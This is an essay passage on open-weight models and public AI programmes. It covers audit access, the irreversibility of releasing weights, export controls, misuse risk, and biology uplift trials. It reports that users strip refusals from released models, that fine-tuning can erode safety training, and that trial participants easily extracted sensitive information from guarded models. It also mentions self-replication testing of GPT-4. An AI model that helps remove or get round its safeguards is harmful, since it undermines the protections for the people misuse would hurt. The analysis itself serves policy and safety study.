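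Individual scores show that releasing weights guarantees little other disclosure. Only IBM published code that let others train and run its model. On five questions about the properties of the training data, including whether outsiders could obtain it, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned a point only for its size. Four companies evaluated the risks of their models before release and published the results with the models, but these three were not among them. Writer, which kept its weights closed, disclosed more than every open developer except IBM.

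Meta's record supports the same conclusion. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta came first in 2023 and last in 2025, although it released weights throughout. Its score fell from 60 to 31 in the latest year alone (Stanford University, 2025). The researchers rewrote most of the questions for 2025 and made several stricter, which may explain part of the fall, but Meta's choices clearly mattered too.

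The index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, including those behind Apertus, OLMo and ALIA. These projects publish much more than weights, and a funder can require the same disclosures from any programme it pays for. The index's results suggest that funders should ask specifically for data, code and evaluation reports, since companies that publish weights often omit them.

### Computing power and corporate control

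In a broader criticism published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accepted that the most open AI systems let people inspect, reuse and extend them. But they argued that this does little to reduce the dominance of large companies, because few organisations can afford the computing power, data and labour needed to build an advanced model and serve it to many people. Openness can even strengthen those companies, because outside developers improve their models and tools for free and learn to build on software such as PyTorch, which began at Meta. Companies can also use talk of openness to resist regulation. Tiwari's chapter for the AI Now Institute cites an earlier version of this argument and concludes that open source will not by itself produce AI in the public interest.

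The criticism describes corporate power well. Someone who finds a serious flaw in Meta's model can publish the finding, but Meta still decides what to train next and whether to release it. The criticism does less damage to the case for auditing, because the finding is useful even if Meta keeps its market position. It also applies only partly to public AI. Unlike a company's release, a programme that trains on a public supercomputer under parliamentary oversight changes who controls the process, though the programme still depends on outside suppliers for its processors.

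Tan, Vincent, Elkins and Sahlgren, whose 2025 paper argued that weights alone are inert, start from a similar worry about cost. They compare open-weight models to a library whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are still free, but the guide decides who benefits. Their figures also show that people mostly use companies' models. In May 2025 the smallest Llama 3.1 model had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for a comparable OLMo model. Yet it is Pythia and OLMo that come with the training data a thorough audit needs.

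The four also defend their proposed publicly funded service against two objections. The first is that governments could simply regulate private developers, and they reply that regulation can curb harm but does little to ensure that people have usable systems. The second is that public bodies are slow and easy to capture, and they reply that well-run ones have produced the internet and GPS. These replies support a public service better than they support releasing weights, because a government could fund the service and keep the weights private.

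The cost of running a model matters less for accountability than for everyday use. Millions of people need to run a model for it to be a public good in their daily lives, but a few independent groups with the skills and equipment may be enough to audit it. Public money could also pay for those groups. Tan and his co-authors point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that hosts open-weight models and lets scholars examine and alter their internal workings remotely, without owning the processors to run them.

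### Supervised access to closed weights

Defenders of closed models argue that if scholars can study a model's internals remotely, a developer could offer the same access to a closed model. On purely technical grounds, this is a good argument. Casper and colleagues, who want deeper audits, describe an interface that lets an auditor run any procedure on the weights without being able to copy them. In their comparison of audit techniques, every method available to someone with the weights is available through such an interface. Alternatively, auditors could work on the developer's premises under confidentiality rules, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. If auditors also received training data and internal test results, they would learn more than they could from downloading the weights. The risk of misuse would be much smaller than with open weights, since nobody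 would leave with a copy.

Such an interface is hard to build well because some combinations of outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Somebody must therefore decide which requests to refuse. Casper and colleagues say that designing flexible, comprehensive and secure interfaces is an open area of research, and they suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

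The larger weakness is that the developer usually decides who can examine a model, what they can examine, and for how long. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In preliminary tests, the centre found it ineffective at doing so. But the testers could not fine-tune the model, and OpenAI did not give them the version it eventually released. By January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, outside audits of leading closed models had still relied on black-box access, as far as the public knew. They report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code, and they call this claim unsubstantiated.

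Developers have reasons to limit access, since an audit can reveal poor performance or careless management and expose a company to lawsuits. Auditors who depend on an invitation also have a reason to avoid offending the developer. By 2025 practice had improved only in some respects. Five of the thirteen companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave outsiders specialised access and roughly how many people had it. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can itself do harm by giving the public and regulators unwarranted confidence in the system.

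Legislators could let a regulator, rather than developers, appoint auditors and set the terms of access. This would be even easier for a public programme, because the state controls the weights and a parliament or national audit office could send its own examiners. Supervised access is therefore a better substitute for open weights in public AI than in private AI, provided the examiners are independent of the ministry running the programme.

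That condition can fail when the government itself is under suspicion. If a ministry uses its own model to flag benefit claims as fraudulent, and ministers control who examines it, then claimants, journalists and opposition politicians have to trust the ministers' choice. With published weights, a group the ministers would not have chosen can test the model independently. It will still need the ministry's records to learn how officials used the flags, and a court or parliament to hold them accountable.

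## Why released weights cannot be recalled

When a ministry publishes its model's weights, unwelcome critics can test the model, but the ministry cannot take their copies back. Recalling a model means withdrawing or correcting it after release so that nobody can use the earlier version. Car makers come close to this because they have a register of owners, and owners want faulty brakes repaired. A developer who publishes weights has no such register, and the people it would most want to reach, those who downloaded the model to misuse it, do not want to give up the old version.

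### How copies spread

A release begins when the developer uploads the weights, usually to Hugging Face. Before the upload, the developer can test the model further, postpone the release or cancel it. Afterwards, other people decide where the files go.

People start downloading a model's weights as soon as they are released. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed one billion downloads by mid-2026 and formed the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That total covers many models and exceeds the number of people who downloaded them, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. It also excludes copies that users pass on by other routes. But even if only one download in a hundred left a lasting copy, and holders deleted 99% of those copies, 100,000 would remain.

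Mirrors make the copies harder to trace. Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, and companies keep models on their own servers so that their products don't depend on someone else's website. Users also share weights over peer-to-peer networks, where everyone who downloads a file can also supply it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copied the weights and put them back online, as the Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

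Once weights are released, volunteers make compressed copies by rounding them. Each copy is a different file from the original, so a hosting site that looks for exact duplicates will miss it. Compression also makes models small enough for ordinary machines. At half a byte per weight, the largest Apertus model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold.

Other people train derivative models from copies of the released weights. After OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, hundreds of versions appeared from which users had deliberately removed the refusals, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They found thousands of such versions of advanced models on Hugging Face. Most people who make derivatives have ordinary purposes, but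 *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Derivatives matter to public AI because many public models are derivatives. SEA-LION, the Singaporean model that the Bertelsmann white paper cites as a good use of public effort, now builds on Qwen, according to National Law Review. If somebody found a serious flaw in that version of Qwen, Alibaba could publish a corrected one, but the Singapore team would have to repeat its own training on the new base, and Alibaba could not make it do so.

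The last step is private use, where someone runs the model on a machine they control, perhaps with no internet connection, and nobody else has a record of what they ask. A hospital may choose an open-weight model for this privacy, to keep patient records in the building. A developer would learn of a harmful private use only if its effects became visible and somebody traced them to the model.

### What the operator of a hosted model can do

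When something goes wrong with a hosted model, its operator can monitor use, refuse a type of request, suspend accounts, correct the model for every customer at once, or withdraw it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists most of these responses and notes that none of them is possible once the weights are published.

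On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that officials were worried about a possible way round the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government's legal footing was uncertain because, as Harvard Law Review points out, nobody has settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. The recall still worked, since the models stopped everywhere and Anthropic could bring one back after changing its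 safeguards.

Advocates of open weights can cite the same episode in their favour. Because of an unpublished letter, customers who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they relied on. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned of the harm if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. A city that runs its own copy does not have to worry that a foreign official will withdraw it, but only because nobody can recall the weights. A public programme could give its own residents part of the same protection by hosting a model under a law that limits when ministers may switch it off, though users abroad would have to trust that law.

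### What the developer can still do after release

A developer who has published weights can still rely on licence terms, ask hosting sites to remove copies, or publish a better model.

Licences work best against companies that are easy to find and have a reputation to protect. Moonshot can probably find a large cloud business that sells its model without the separate agreement its licence requires. It is much less likely to find a criminal, who would ignore the licence anyway. Meta's Llama licence prohibits military use, yet people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. The Apache 2.0 licences of Apertus, OLMo and ALIA contain no such restrictions.

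A hosting site can delete a model or stop listing it in searches. This deters casual users, who tend to download whatever is easy to find, and could make versions without refusals less convenient to obtain. But people who already have copies keep them, as the WizardLM-2 case showed. A free licence also weakens a developer's request to take copies down, because the developer has no copyright claim against people it has already allowed to redistribute the model.

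A better successor draws people away from a flawed model without enforcement. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues, so many users evidently do move on. This helps when the flaw is something users dislike, such as bias against some job applicants, but not when it is a dangerous ability, because the old model still has that ability and the successor may have more of it.

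### Hardware and hosting firms

The largest models spread more slowly than small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Most people who use a model of that size rent it from a hosting firm. The firm has much the same control over its customers as the original developer would, so a government that wants to limit a published model can pressure hosting firms.

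The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order, described by Lawfare, that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, along with trade restrictions on Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Such an order could make Kimi K3 much harder to use in the United States, but it would not reach hosts in other countries or people running smaller models at home.

Hardware is also a weaker barrier to a funded group than to an individual. A group can rent processors from a cloud company and load the weights itself instead of using a hosting firm's service. Mozilla suggests a minimum of 64 processors for Kimi K3, which would cost about 190 dollars an hour if each rented for three dollars an hour. The cloud company might see only a customer renting machines. A group can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, and run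 it on cheaper equipment. The smaller model is usually less capable, so for a time the size of a model like Kimi K3 will keep most people who could download it from using its full abilities.

### Export controls after publication

American export law generally does not cover technology that anyone may obtain and pass on. The Biden administration kept to that principle in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule required a licence to send those weights to any country but exempted open-weight models, apart from some derivatives that a developer had trained further, as a National Law Review article explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, removed the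 classification in a new rule on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same rule requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far more than anyone needs to run Kimi K3, so the rule can slow the training of new models but does little to control copies of those already released. It may also face a legal challenge. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a bill that would have given the bureau clearer authority over remote access.

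China proposed export controls on model weights in October 2026. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or ranks in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four Chinese models above the size threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the training threshold. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry said that technology already in the public domain through open release would be exempt, and that open-source exports would receive automatic licences in some cases.

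ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, ten days before the public consultation closed. The timing fits that incentive, though Moonshot already published its models regularly and may have released this one on its usual schedule. Any government that announces a control on future releases and exempts past ones creates the same incentive.

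### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature tried to require a form of recall in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above 100 million dollars. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives. Open-source developers objected that nobody could promise to stop copies running on other people's computers. Wiener accepted the point and amended the bill so that the duty applied only to models and derivatives under the developer's control. A company that had published its weights could then have complied by switching off its own service, even though downloaded copies would have kept running.

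The bill treated responsibility for harm differently. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other "critical harms" caused by their models or derivatives, including derivatives they could not switch off. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who used more computing than that and spent over 10 million dollars would have made a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties. Nearly all fine-tuning uses far less, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every altered copy. In practice, the developer had to act on that responsibility before release, when it could still test the model or hold the weights back.

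Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Stolen weights

Defenders of open release reply that nobody can guarantee the recall of a closed model either, because someone might steal its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to attack the systems that store weights. They judged that stopping the most capable states would need much stronger security than companies then had. Weights can also leak without a sophisticated attack. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating.

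The reply is right that recall is a matter of degree. A hosted service cannot take back answers it has already given, and a theft may go unnoticed. But publishing weights is certain to make them available to everyone, while a developer that keeps them private can make theft less likely and limit the damage if it happens. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep the copy to itself, so the developer can still monitor everyone who uses the official service and refuse requests. The developer loses most of that advantage if the thief publishes the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

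Public programmes should take the reply seriously because many train their models on supercomputers shared by hundreds of research groups, and these are harder to guard than a company's private data centre. A programme that withheld its weights for safety but stored them carelessly would lose the benefits of openness and still run much of the risk.

### The value of waiting

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publishing them can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land. An owner who clears a forest and then learns that it was worth more standing can't bring it back, while an owner who waits can still clear it next year, knowing more. Arrow and Fisher showed that if waiting brings useful information,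 even someone who doesn't mind taking risks has a reason to hold back.

For a model release, suppose the information comes from a safety test. Testing first is worthwhile when

p × c × L > b × t

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, c is the share of dangers the test catches, L is the loss if a dangerous model gets out, b is the benefit of release per month and t is the length of the test in months. Take some invented figures. Release earns 1 unit a month and the test lasts three months, so waiting costs 3. The test catches half of all dangers, and a danger that it misses costs 500.

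| Chance of danger | Form of release | Expected loss that testing first prevents | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Open weights | 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 | 3 | Test first |
| 0.5% | Open weights | 0.005 × 0.5 × 500 = 1.25 | 3 | Release now |
| 2% | Hosted access | 0.02 × 0.5 × 25 = 0.25 | 3 | Start the service now |

With open weights, waiting is better once the chance of danger passes 1.2%. The last row covers a hosted service whose operator is assumed to notice the trouble and withdraw the model, which limits the loss to 25. Early hosted use is then better than waiting even at a 2% chance of danger. A programme could also host the model during the test and publish the weights afterwards if the test found nothing. If hosting provided two-thirds of the benefit of open release, the programme would gain 2 units during the three-month test, against an expected loss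 of at most 0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the company fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. It then released the weights. Had the tests gone badly, OpenAI could still have withheld the model, whereas a month after release it could have done little more than publish a warning.

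The answer in any real case depends heavily on c, the share of dangers the test catches, which nobody knows. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If the test caught only a tenth of dangers, waiting would prevent an expected loss of 1 at a 2% chance of danger, and the delay would not be worthwhile. But the release would still carry an expected loss of 0.02 × 500 = 10, so a programme with poor tests would have a reason to keep the model hosted for much longer than three months.

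The loss L should include only harm that the programme's own release adds, so it is smaller if a company has already published an equally capable model. Advocates can also argue that b, the monthly benefit of prompt release, is larger than it looks, because schools and agencies that sign up with a commercial service during the delay may never switch back, and that loss is hard to reverse too. If b were 2 units, the three-month test would forgo 6 units of benefit and would no longer be worthwhile at a 2% chance of danger.

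## How much misuse an open release adds

The calculation about waiting used an invented figure for the loss from a dangerous release. Nobody has a reliable estimate, partly because some of the misuse would happen without the release. Since 2023, safety researchers and defenders of open weights have argued largely about how large that share is.

### The objection and the marginal-risk reply

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes the proliferation objection at length. It focuses on models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks, and on extreme harms such as new biological weapons or attacks on power grids. It argues that publishing the weights of such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders.

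With open-source software, publishing code usually helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often fix a bug completely and deliver the fix through an automatic update. Seger and colleagues argued that AI models are different, because developers often cannot find the cause of a dangerous behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and a user who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to install an update that removes it. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative and expected the balance to vary between models.

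They also answered the argument that few people can afford large models. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, but that anyone could rent the processors to run it for about 4 dollars an hour. Some attackers may need only a few answers, for example to find one serious weakness in the software that runs a power station.

Seger and colleagues thought open release had so far done much more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most dangerous level. But they expected some later models to be too risky to release, at least until society had better defences. They did not think it mattered whether a model led the field, since a model can trail the best and still be dangerous.

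"Counterfactual possession", a term from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, is the chance that an attacker would get the same knowledge without the publication. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) centred their reply on a similar idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the risk of an open model is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. The 25 authors included academics at Princeton and Stanford and staff of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, which publish or promote open models.

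They proposed six steps for analysing any kind of misuse. Take phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes the attackers, their resources and their method, such as a small gang that writes personalised emails to a company's staff.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals were sending phishing emails long before anyone released an open model.
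3. List the existing defences. Email services already filter out many of these messages, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The question is whether the gang succeeds more often with the open model than with its other tools, including closed models whose safeguards people can sometimes get round.
5. Consider how easily defenders can adapt, for instance by training better filters.
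6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis may assume that filters will keep up as models get better and cheaper.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said these studies were insufficient evidence of added harm, but did not say they were wrong. For example, one study tested whether an open model would give accurate information about pandemic viruses, but people can also find such information online.

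The six steps include no rule for who bears the burden of proof. A defender of open weights can point out that nobody has shown much added harm. A safety researcher can answer that nobody has ruled it out, and that the burden should fall on the developer because a release is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

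The US government reached a similar view in a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report's *Public Safety* chapter concluded that no current model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than internet sources did. It called the marginal risk of open weights uncertain for both these weapons and cyberattacks. The report recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, without restricting open weights for the time being.

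That conclusion fitted the evidence of the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack. Teams with a language model and the internet produced plans about as viable as those of teams with only the internet. The experiment used models from the summer of 2023, and with so few teams it could easily have missed a modest effect.

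NTIA warned that its finding might not hold for models that were much better at reasoning through several steps. Developers began releasing such models within months, and open ones followed soon after. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it compared the model with its best closed one on questions about practical laboratory biology. According to Zhang, whose Tsinghua project summarises the test, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, and the best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. NTIA's statement that no model offers uplift is therefore out of date as a description of what models know, though these scores do not show whether that knowledge leads to successful attacks.

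### Added harm as a calculation

For one kind of misuse, the marginal risk of a release comes down to a short formula:

added harm = (A₁ × s₁ − A₀ × s₀) × h

Here A₁ is the number of attempts per year with the release and s₁ is the share of them that succeed. A₀ and s₀ are the same quantities without the release, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud, and an open release raises their success rate from 1.0% to 1.4%. That adds four successes a year, from 10 to 14. If each success costs its victim 50,000 dollars, the added harm is 200,000 dollars a year, which the benefits of a useful public model could easily exceed.

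A release can also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the easier method brought in another 500 fraudsters, there would be 1,500 × 1.4% = 21 successes, and the release would add 11 instead of four. Studies of misuse usually measure the success rate but not the number of attempts.

Few people attempt biological attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who points out that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that those who do rarely have the skill and resources for a biological attack. Suppose there are two attempts a year and the release raises the success rate from 1.0% to 1.4%, as before. The release would then add 0.008 successes a year, or one every 125 years. If each success killed a million people, that would be an average of 8,000 additional deaths a year. The figure would be a tiny fraction of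 that if there were far fewer serious attempts, or if most attacks killed a handful of people. The number of attempts and the deaths per attack matter as much as the success rate, but no experiment can measure them.

The same article quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who worries about both the number of attempts and the success rate. He thinks that there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if AI made it easy.

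A single success rate also hides large differences between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and still have to do the physical work themselves. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information may be worth more to them. States gain proportionally less because they are already capable, though even a small improvement could matter a great deal. A careful estimate would apply the formula to each kind of attacker separately and add up the results.

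### What trials in biology found

The best evidence on success rates in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI models. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in virus. They received safety training and lessons in using AI, but no instructions for the tasks.

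The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In keeping human cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

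Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing that the planned one had little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

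With 1,000 attempts and a success rate of 1.0% without AI, the formula's central estimate gives about four extra successes a year. The interval runs from about three fewer successes than without AI to about sixteen more. The ratio describes one laboratory task, though. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. An attacker must also obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

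The models in the trial often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's account of a later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, made the same point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Models that make fewer mistakes might therefore help novices more, though they would change little if novices failed because they lacked laboratory practice. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no published randomised trial appears to have repeated the laboratory test with 2026 models.

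The same generation of models helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert results, novices with AI beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. Hindustan Times reports that on one of these sets, which tests the ability to work out why a virology experiment has failed, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%.

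Novices were getting much less from the models than the models could offer, and may do better as people learn to use them. Most participants with AI reported little trouble getting sensitive information from models that had safeguards, which suggests that hosted access was not a strong barrier in 2025. This weakens the proliferation objection, because the harm that open weights add depends partly on how well safeguards on closed models block misuse.

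The 1.42 figure measures work at a laboratory bench and the 4.16 figure measures answers to questions, so they are not estimates of the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing results across such different kinds of study. Together, the two trials suggest that a model's advice helps much less once the user has to carry it out, at least for a novice using the models of 2025.

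Greater success in the laboratory also does not raise the risk of disaster in equal measure. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a hypothetical fivefold gain from AI in a future version of the Active Site trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can check this judgement against past cases, but it shows how steeply informed people discount laboratory results when they estimate real danger.

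Both trials compared AI with no AI and mainly used closed models, so they measure what a capable model adds beyond the internet. A particular release adds that much only if people can't already get a similar model. How much of the gain open release could spread depends on how good open models are at biology. Guerra's team at RAND found that several open-weight models were comparable to the leading models and that people can remove their safeguards cheaply. *BioStudyBench* (2026) found a clearer gap on 25 tasks that involved analysing data from recent biomedical studies. Open-weight models completed 70% of them on average and closed models 89%, though the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 81% and beat one of the four closed ones. These tests cover ordinary research and may not predict skill at making weapons. But open models trail closed ones by months, so today's best open models are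 probably at least as capable as the closed models that the novices used in 2025.

### Sexual imagery from open image models

Open image models have already done serious harm. Kapoor and colleagues found a "considerable" marginal risk for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, but judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time.

People made such images long before open models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues took this into account when they applied their six steps. Abusers had used Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Open models made it possible to produce realistic images of a particular person, and once someone shares a version made for this purpose, people with no technical skill can use it. Many of these models run on a laptop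 or phone. Nearly every attempt succeeds, so in the formula the added harm comes mainly from how many people try and how many images each makes.

Official counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material have risen steeply, although they do not record which model made each image. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that runs Britain's hotline for reporting such material, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a single month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation found that offenders preferred free image models that they could run offline, where no company could see what they were doing. It confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023, and found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

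The figures for other victims are less complete. South Korean police recorded about 1,200 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024, compared with 180 in 2023, and most of the suspects they caught were teenagers. Wide press coverage that August encouraged more victims to come forward, so the number of offences may have grown less than the number of reports. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the harm is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

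Hosted image models cause this harm as well. In January 2026, users of the social network X got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and girls in photographs. X's owner, xAI, restricted the feature after a public outcry, but nobody can restrict the copies of older image models that people already have. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was generally too late to stop these models from spreading. They recommended action against versions made specifically for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

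This experience weakens the argument that open models only let people do what they could already do. Older tools existed, but the release of better ones made the abuse far easier and more common. The experience is less directly relevant to public AI, because most public programmes build language models. A programme releasing an image model would have good reason to remove sexual images and pictures of children from its training data, and to test whether users could easily restore the model's ability to make abusive images.

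### When a stronger model is already free

Releasing a model's weights should add almost no misuse if attackers can already download a stronger model. Developers already use this argument to justify releases. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a new programming model with three open models, including gpt-oss, on chemical and biological tests. The new model did no better, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

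The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a test in which novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Scored against a list of 14 things that a workable plan should contain, the plans averaged 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. The group was small, the test covered only one pathogen, Reflection was assessing its own product, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Still, the gap is so large that Beam probably adds very little for such users while Kimi K3 is freely available.

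The same reasoning applies to Apertus, OLMo and ALIA, but the formula shows where it could fail. The table uses 1,000 attempts a year and invented success rates of 1.0% without any capable free model and 1.4% with the best free model now available.

| Situation when the public model comes out | Successes a year without it | Successes a year with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model is free, and the public one raises success to 1.4% | 10 | 14 | 4 |
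| A stronger model is already free | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| A stronger model is free, but 100 of the 1,000 attackers can use only the public one, which raises their success from 1.0% to 1.2% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| The public model is the best free one and raises success to 2.0%, and a company's free model matches it after three months | 18.5 | 20 | 1.5 |

The third row covers attackers who cannot use the stronger model, perhaps because of its language or the hardware it needs. A public model trained for a neglected language might help someone who speaks only that language. This hardly matters for biological weapons, since a person able to attempt one can probably read English or another major language. It matters more for fraud, because fraudsters need fluent local prose. NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help cyber attackers most with deceptive messages. If the strong free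 models write clumsy Basque or Icelandic, a public model that writes it well could add some fraud even though it is worse at everything else. That fluency is also the reason to build the model, and filters trained on the model could catch some of the messages.

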